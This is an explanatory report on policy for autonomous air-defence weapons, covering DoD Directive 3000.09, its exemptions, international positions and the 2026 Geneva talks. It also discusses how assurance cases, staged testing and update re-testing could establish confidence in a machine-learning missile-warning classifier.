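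Automation could also help in cases like Gettysburg by checking the equipment instead of the targets. Software could continually compare the aircraft known to be friendly with the IFF replies the ship receives, and warn the crew when replies are missing. This would not need machine learning, but it would need a separate source of aircraft positions, which was also unreliable that night.

None of this shows that fewer people would die if software decided alone. Showing that would require comparing, on the same tracks, crews alone, software alone, and crews using software. The tracks would have to include some on which the equipment has failed.

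The argument for speed is strongest where a mistake does not fire a weapon, as with the intelligence tool that American special operations crews used against Iran, described in the previous section. Seck reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate a small team built the tool on the first day of the operation because MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were at risk. The team put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Nine crew members used software "bots" to convert the intelligence and send it on.

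A mobile missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could move almost 17 km in the roughly 25 minutes people had needed to pass on a warning, far enough to make the warning useless or even harmful. In three seconds it moves about 33 metres. Having people approve every message would remove most of this advantage, while a false warning would usually cause a detour and waste some fuel.

Missed warnings are more dangerous. If the tool fails to pass on a report, the person supervising it may not notice, because nothing appears on the screen. A crew used to getting warnings within seconds may take the silence to mean the route is safe, which is the error of omission Kahn and colleagues describe. Conley gave no figure for how often the tool missed a threat.

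## What human control do militaries and states require?

American policy does not require a person to approve each shot. The main rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and the weapon may then pick its own targets. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, stresses in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that the rule does not mean a human in the loop, and that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have claimed that it does.

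The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both torpedoes and anti-missile guns, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

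### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, however simple or advanced the software is.

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

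For the decision to fire, a semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop and an operator-supervised one has a human on the loop.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile, but an operator must decide which targets to engage. The operator may select a whole group at once, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An officer who approves fire on the six tracks of one raid is probably using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead lets the battery fire at anything it classifies as a cruise missile, the weapon is autonomous, and a classification error can lead directly to a shot.

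These categories depend on how the weapon is meant to work. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes no minimum decision time and no minimum share of errors that the operator must catch. Under this definition, an operator who approves four shots in 13 seconds without checking any of them has still selected the targets.

### Testing and senior review

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against adversaries who adapt. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within those limits, it must break off or request operator input. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI with new data.

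The duties continue after the weapon enters service. Changes to its software require new tests, and the military service that owns it must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. Such changes can hurt performance, as happened when the Air Force's experimental program of 2021 did badly after a change of sensor and angle.

The directive does not set a required number of trials or a maximum error rate. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. Its definition of failure also allows some risk, because the weapon must still be useful. Unintended engagements have to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

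Operators need a display that shows which actions are theirs to take, which the weapon will take, and whether the system is working. The crew of USS Gettysburg trusted identification equipment that had repeatedly failed, and no display showed them whether it was working.

An autonomous weapon normally needs two further approvals from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that operators can understand the weapon and that lawyers have reviewed it.

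Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. A developer may retrain a learned model many times a year, but the directive leaves to judgment how much retraining makes the model substantially different.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver.

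Outsiders know little about how the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it since the original 2012 directive. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. Congress has asked for annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Legislators should learn from those reports how the review is being used, but the public may not.

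### The exemption for missile defence

Many air-defence weapons do not need the senior review even when they fire by themselves. The Department of Defense exempts an autonomous weapon that meets four conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- It provides local defence of an installation with people in it, or of a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard.
- It responds to an attack that is time-critical or that tries to overwhelm the defence with numbers.
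- It selects and engages *materiel* targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people.

The weapon can be some distance from the base it protects if a network connects them. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels during operations. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and an understandable display, and officials should record why the exemption applies.

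Each condition is open to dispute. A ship's gun clearly provides local defence, but a network that protects a whole country from cruise missiles probably does not. The directive does not specify whether a piloted aircraft is a materiel target. The exemption depends on the intended target, so a gun designed to shoot at missiles qualifies even if it sometimes misidentifies a jet as a missile.

The supervision condition is hard to meet at short range. A missile approaching at 300 metres a second covers 2 km in under seven seconds. If a gun opens fire at that distance and the target is actually a friendly aircraft flying at a similar speed, an operator who takes five seconds to recognise the mistake and press the switch may well be too late. At that range, the useful judgment comes earlier, when someone decides in which directions and during which hours the gun may fire by itself.

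### Four systems under the directive

The table classifies four kinds of system under the directive. The classifications are interpretations of the text, because the Pentagon has not published rulings on these cases.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning classifier | Outside, if it only informs people | No | Making it part of a weapon |
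| Aircraft that evades by itself | Outside if unarmed; if armed, evasion alone does not make it an autonomous weapon | No | Software that selects targets and fires |
| Recommender of interceptors | Semi-autonomous, if it is part of a weapon and an operator selects the targets | No | Firing without an operator's selection |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Exempt under the four conditions | Use against people, or beyond local defence |

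The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a classifier that only warns an analyst. Under a Pentagon memo on counter-drone equipment, passive sensors are similarly not weapons and will not face extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. But if the same classifier also supplied targets to a missile battery, it would perform one of the functions listed in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the battery's tests would have to cover it. The Defense Innovation Unit plans to use the same alerts in workflows with and without an analyst, so the directive could cover the software in one workflow but not in another.

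The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an unarmed test aircraft that dodges a simulated missile. An armed fighter is a weapon system, but it does not select or engage a target by turning away from a missile. It is less clear whether the directive covers automatic jamming. If jamming a missile's seeker counts as force, it is probably non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which the directive separately exempts from senior review.

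Planning software that recommends actions from a separate computer, like the tools in the DASH experiments, may not count as part of a weapon. Software inside a battery's control system does count, but the battery remains semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this distinction is out of date and that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, whichever weapon delivers the force. The argument is persuasive for air defence, because a wrong label in that software can send an interceptor at an airliner even if the interceptor works perfectly. However, a broad definition could also subject routine planning tools to a review meant for weapons.

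A close-in gun is a rapid-firing weapon that a ship uses as its last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, selects and shoots targets without further human input, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon even if its software is decades old and contains no machine learning. It is the only one of the four systems that certainly meets that definition, but it also fits the exemption best.

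### American policy in 2026

The directive may have changed since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, requires that people be able to monitor and correct it, and keeps commanders accountable for using it lawfully. These requirements do not establish how much human judgment the updated directive would demand.

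Other documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

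A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of its current AI tools, but the directive permits more autonomy than the official described, and Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes for decades.

Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, signed the counter-drone memo on 28 September. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and says lawyers should finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Delay leads to deaths when drones are already attacking. But officials under pressure could easily give too little weight to the risk of using a system, because a delay is easy to record, while a rare misidentification may not show up until the weapon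 has been in use for months.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment requirement and the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), to meet the judgment requirement, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses.

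Such records could be very valuable because they might show whether other ships had near misses like the missile that passed just behind the second jet from the Truman's group. But the committee's text was only a draft, and it also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. It relied heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose proposed budget the administration had cut by two-thirds.

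Written principles also depend on people to apply them. In October the GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because distribution shift often becomes visible only after deployment.

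### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement may be real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon starts. The policy therefore allows an automatic mode against missiles, as the American rule does.

The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, followed in 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that is not a weapon, and requires the ministry's organisations to assess ethical risks and name senior officers responsible for AI. It would therefore apply to a British missile-warning classifier even if the classifier only informed an analyst. In the United States, the comparable duties for such software come from general AI principles, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover it.

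NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in defence in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles do not specify who must approve a shot, so each member state decides that for its own forces.

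China told the Geneva expert group in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, hardly any weapons would qualify. A close-in gun with an off switch would be acceptable, as would many far more dangerous weapons.

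| | Who must judge | When | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commanders and operators; senior officials for some weapons | Before development, before fielding and in use | Realistic tests and legal review |
| Britain | People whose role depends on the context | In real time or when setting limits | Risk assessment and assurance during the system's life |
| NATO | Members decide, with clear human responsibility | Throughout the system's life | Testing within well-defined uses |
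| China | People who keep control of the weapon | In use, with the ability to stop it at any time | No specific tests in the 2022 position |

The American directive is the most detailed on procedure. None of the four positions includes a published limit on the rate of mistaken shots, and all of them can be compatible with a weapon that fires without approval for each shot.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed common rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons already come under the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Countries disagree about whether to add a binding protocol specifically for these weapons.

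In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

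The review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ended without a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

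Critics thought the outcome had been watered down. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were cancelled after Russia objected on procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and the Associated Press, also describes Russian obstruction and an American refusal to back binding rules. Ukraine, which defends itself against missiles and drones every day, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

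The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states supported a committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. InfoCom mentions observers and former military officials who think states should prepare for a process outside the convention. Such a process could produce a stricter treaty, but the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

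### How much freedom should defensive weapons have?

The best argument for wider autonomy in air defence is that waiting for a person to decide can let missiles through. Most missiles are uncrewed, so destroying one kills nobody on board. An air-defence weapon also protects a limited area and acts only when something approaches, so its use is easier to predict than that of a drone searching a town for targets.

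Most proposals to ban autonomous weapons would allow those that defend against missiles. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban those that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. A gun that shoots only at missiles, in a small area and for a short time, would probably remain legal under both proposals. A gun with a learned classifier that fails in unfamiliar conditions might be banned, because people could not predict what it would shoot at.

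The objection is that a weapon meant for uncrewed targets can still hit a crewed aircraft, as in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, because it aims at whatever its sensors and software take to be a missile. Human approval did not prevent the Gettysburg shootdown, so these cases support better identification as much as human control.

An invented example shows when requiring an operator to approve each shot is worth the delay. Suppose 20 missiles approach while 30 friendly aircraft are nearby. The software misidentifies 2% of friendly aircraft as missiles, and the operator catches 80% of those mistakes. Waiting for approval lets an extra 10% of the missiles through. On average, approval saves 30 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.48 aircraft but allows two more missile hits. Approval is worthwhile only if losing an aircraft is more than about four times as bad as being hit by a missile.

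If only one missile approaches, requiring approval adds at most 0.1 hits, and probably fewer because the crew has more time for it. Approval is then worthwhile unless a hit is almost five times as bad as losing an aircraft. This supports limiting the exemption to time-critical and mass attacks, as the directive does. It also means that someone has to switch off the automatic mode when the raid ends, because the mode is much harder to justify once most objects in the sky are returning friendly aircraft.

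Commanders could also allow automatic fire only at objects that move in ways no crewed aircraft can. This would include a ballistic warhead travelling several kilometres a second but not a cruise missile at 800 km/h, which is the speed of an airliner. People would still decide whether to fire when a missile is most likely to be confused with a crewed aircraft, but the rule would depend on the system tracking the object correctly.

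## What evidence should a system have before it is used?

American rules require "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but the public directive does not specify how much evidence that takes. One way to settle this for a particular system is to write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. The main claim depends on several smaller ones, each supported by test results or other evidence that a reviewer can inspect. Engineers call the argument a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

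### A missile warning for a transport aircraft

Suppose an air force wants to buy warning software for a slow transport aircraft. Infrared cameras on the aircraft already follow hot, moving objects. The new software classifies each object as a missile or as something harmless. If it is a missile, a tone sounds and a symbol shows the pilot its direction. The top claim might read as follows, with invented figures here and in the rest of the example:

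> Version 1.0 of the classifier, with this camera and this computer, is acceptable for alerting the pilot to five listed types of shoulder-fired missile, by day or night, over land, at heights of 300 to 3,000 metres and in visibility of at least 5 km.

The claim does not cover connecting the software to the flare dispenser, or flights over the sea, where sunlight glints off the waves.

"Acceptable" also needs a standard. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests basing it on the performance of an existing system, safety standards, or the views of experts and users. Suppose the aircraft's current equipment gives a usable warning of 85% of launches, and the air force requires at least 90% from the new system.

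AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside the software. It has six stages:

1. Engineers work out how errors by the learned component could contribute to an accident, and give that component a safety requirement.
2. They turn the requirement into something measurable. In the guidance's driving example, the car must identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. This becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% too large in any dimension.
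3. They define, collect and check the data.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify that the model meets the requirement.
6. They install the model in the complete system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a written part of the argument, and a bad result can send the engineers back to any earlier stage.

For the transport aircraft, the first two stages might go like this. The camera follows 97% of missiles, and the crew responds in time to 98% of alerts. If the classifier reports a share d of the missiles the camera follows, the crew responds in time to 0.97 × d × 0.98 of all missiles. For this to reach 90%, d must be at least 94.7%, so the classifier can miss only about 5% of the missiles the camera follows.

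The AMLAS argument assumes that the requirement from the wider system is correct. If 90% is too low, or if the aircraft often flies in visibility worse than 5 km, even a flawless safety case for the classifier will not reveal the problem. Hawkins and colleagues leave the question of whether the requirement is correct to the safety case for the whole system, which here is the aircraft.

### Six claims that a test could defeat

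| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the stated limits | Counts of recordings by missile type, height, terrain, visibility and time of day | One missile type has no night recordings |
| The classifier misses at most 5% of missiles and raises at most one false alarm per 50 flight hours | Missile firings on a test range, validated simulations and recorded routine flights | It misses 12% of missiles over snow |
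| Its confidence is calibrated | Scores compared with true labels on withheld recordings | In haze, scores of 90% are right 60% of the time |
| It flags unfamiliar input | Tests with a missile type and a landscape left out of training | It calls the left-out missile harmless and raises no flag |
| The crew responds well | Simulator missions with true, false and missing alerts | Crews who have heard many false alarms react too late |
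| Updates do no harm | Old and new versions compared on the same data | The new version misses more missiles of one type |

The limits on misses and false alarms need different tests. By the formula for failure-free trials, detecting 59 missiles without a miss would support the 5% limit at 95% confidence. Testing each of the five missile types separately to that standard would take 295 missiles. Few programmes could afford that many firings, so most of this evidence will probably come from simulation. False alarms are much cheaper to count, because every alarm on a routine flight in a peaceful area is false. The limit of one per 50 hours requires about 150 flight hours with no false alarm, or about 390 hours with three. Those flights must cover the terrain and seasons in the top claim.

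Calibration has to hold in each condition as well as on average. With 100 recordings in haze and scores near 90%, chance alone can shift the measured share of correct answers by about six percentage points, so a handful of recordings would prove very little. Testers may also have to adjust the scores to account for how rarely missiles appear in real use.

Flagging an unfamiliar object causes a problem, because a pilot does not have two minutes to examine it. The software might play a different tone for "possible missile", but testers should then count a wrong "possible missile" as a false alarm. Otherwise the classifier could meet its false-alarm limit by flagging half of all objects.

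If a real launch occurs once in 5,000 flight hours, a crew will hear roughly 100 false alarms for every real one. A simulator session in which half the alerts are real would therefore overestimate how quickly crews react. A fairer test would use crews who have flown with the system for several weeks. It would take 149 timely responses in a row to support the assumed 98% rate.

### When the case becomes paperwork

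An assurance case can include many documents. The AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. A team can easily start to treat finishing the documents as the goal. The people who write the case usually want the product to enter service and start from the conclusion that it is safe, so they may accept every favourable test and look for mistakes only in the unfavourable ones.

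In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who compiled it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that this is an argument for independent review and for a duty to look for evidence against the case's claims. Reviewers can write down before the tests which results would defeat each claim, as the table does. People who do not work for the developer then try to produce those results, and the case has to include the tests that went badly. In 2023 the National Academies made a similar recommendation to the US Air Force, calling for *red teams*, groups that look for weaknesses by attacking a system as an opponent would.

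In 2019 or 2020, an update to one of the models in Project Maven, the American targeting system, scored worse than the version already in use. All earlier updates had brought improvements, and users needed this one immediately, so the team could easily have blamed the test. Instead, it tested again with more data, got the same result and held the update back. According to the National Academies, the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had not tested the update enough before supplying it. The Maven team caught the problem because it had its own test data, which the vendor had never seen.

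Independent reviewers can still miss an error that they share with the developer, for example if both rely on the same model of the missile. Review also takes time. If the new classifier raises usable warnings from 85% to 90%, pilots fly with the worse equipment until the review ends. That is a reason to give reviewers enough staff and early access to the data.

### Guidance before and after 2023

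When the National Academies published their study in 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and the Pentagon's operational test office had issued no formal guidance on it. Projects made up their own methods. The study also found no clear line between *developmental* testing, which checks a product against its technical specification, and *operational* testing, which checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with it in realistic conditions. It recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior official with authority over all AI testing.

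*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has since filled much of the gap in guidance. It covers operational testing of AI throughout the Department of Defense and explicitly includes missile defence systems. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. This set should resemble real operations and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also evaluate whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

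The manual lets each programme set its own pass marks. It also allows the independent data to be synthetic, so a classifier could pass a test on simulated missiles that share the faults of its training data. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would cover the imagined classifier but probably not the agents that flew the X-62A.

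Pentagon manuals set out requirements, and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. After the manual, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and one on autonomous systems (2025) in September.

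AMLAS is voluntary guidance and not a military rule, but a British team could use it to organise the evidence that JSP 936 requires for a learned component.

### Five tests in order

The Project Maven team checked its data, then tested each model on its own, in an integration laboratory and finally in live flights. The project had no formal performance requirements, so acceptance depended mainly on the team and the users agreeing that a model had done well enough. An assurance case sets the pass mark in advance, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a product that people want.

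For the transport aircraft, the cheapest test is to run the classifier on recordings withheld from training. This shows whether the network has learned to recognise missiles or has only memorised its training images. But a recording doesn't change in response to the software's output. In flight, the pilot may turn after an alert, which moves the missile to another part of the image or into another camera's view.

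A simulation can include that turn, because the simulated view changes with the aircraft's movement. It can also combine conditions that nobody has recorded, such as two missiles approaching from opposite sides at dusk. But it usually runs on an ordinary computer and replaces the real camera with a mathematical model.

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the aircraft's own electronics process artificial signals. Suppose the camera delivers 20 images a second, and the network takes 40 milliseconds per image on the developers' workstation but 120 on the aircraft's computer. On the aircraft, it can process only about eight images a second and must skip the rest. The first two tests would not reveal this unless someone had measured the speed of the aircraft's computer. Engineers may also compress a network to fit a smaller computer, which can change its outputs. The Department of Defense tells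 testers to consider that effect.

Live flights expose the system to things that nobody thought to simulate, such as dirt on the camera window, vibration or the heat of the aircraft's own engines. The crew also has to hear the warning tone over real noise while working. But a test programme may last only a hundred hours over a few ranges, and any missile attack is still simulated.

The last step is limited use with recording. If 20 aircraft each fly 60 hours a month, together they collect 1,200 hours of recordings monthly, across many places and seasons. At first, the software can record its alerts without sounding them. At the permitted rate it would record 24 false alarms a month, enough for engineers to start finding common causes. Once the tones are on, engineers can also use the recordings to see how crews behave after months of false alarms.

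Some self-driving cars save data selectively when the software and the driver disagree, according to the National Academies. On the transport aircraft, a disagreement could be an alert that the pilot ignored, or flares that the pilot released without an alert. A missile that both the pilot and the software overlook causes no disagreement, so the recorder should also save random periods in which nothing seemed to happen.

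A system that does well in one test still needs to go through the later ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions he called redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

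Before the order, the office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89, and the difference is unexplained. Both sources give 30 positions after the cuts. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, about half of GAO's starting figure. Air warfare, which presumably includes missile warning for aircraft, fell from 14 positions to four, then rose to six.

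The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per position still rose, from about three to almost four.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in defending their office, but GAO itself concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do all its work.

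Operational testing continues despite the cuts, because the military services have their own agencies that plan and run the tests. But those agencies belong to the services that buy the weapons, while the Pentagon office checks their work from outside. With fewer specialists, the office is less likely to notice that a case for missile-warning software contains no night recordings. A product as small as the imagined classifier might not be on its list.

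### Which tests to repeat after an update

Opponents change their weapons, so a classifier needs retraining, and the evidence for the old version may not apply to the retrained one. Lockheed Martin, which makes the Aegis system, says in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) that learning from the system's radar data used to take weeks or months and, with AI, now takes days or hours. The company published no test results with this claim.

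Specialists at Lockheed Martin analyse data from the ships and produce new weight files for the learned model. The certified software around the model stays the same, which the company says lets it automate comprehensive testing. Keeping that software unchanged lowers the risk of a crash or a new security hole. But the weights determine which tracks the model treats as threats, so new weights can change any of its answers.

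An update can also raise the average detection rate while making the system worse at detecting some types of missile. Suppose the old version detects 95% of missiles of each of ten types, while the new one detects 98% for nine types but only 75% for the tenth. If all ten types are equally common, the average rises to 95.7%, but the system misses five times as many missiles of the tenth type. Testers therefore need separate results for each missile type and each condition.

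The National Academies recommended an operational test before each substantive update to AI that can lead to lethal effects. A realistic simulation could be enough, and the amount of testing would depend on the size of the change. For the transport aircraft, a reasonable plan might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New alert threshold | Withheld recordings; crew tests if the number of alarms changes noticeably |
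| New weights, same limits of use | Withheld recordings for each missile type, calibration, flagging, simulation, hardware in the loop, then a period of silent recording |
| New missile type or region | All of the above, with new independent data, and live flights |
| New camera or computer | All five tests in order |
| New tone or display | Crew tests and hardware in the loop |

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to get through. Suppose an update that makes the classifier worse has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. And if a test can't detect a drop of half a percentage point, ten such drops could also take detection from 95% to 90% without any update failing. Testers should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version they first approved. They also need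 fresh test data, because developers gradually learn what passes. The Department of Defense wants the independent test set to grow over time.

Someone outside the development team should approve each update, but this becomes difficult at the speed Lockheed Martin wants. The company wants to process the data on the ships themselves so that Aegis could learn almost in real time. If ten ships each retrained once a day, they would produce 300 versions a month, too many for any test office to review one by one. The Navy could instead approve a set of automatic tests and limits in advance, and require every ship to keep the last approved version. The Pentagon already instructs testers in its manual to support a return to earlier versions when performance becomes a problem, but this depends on someone noticing the problem.
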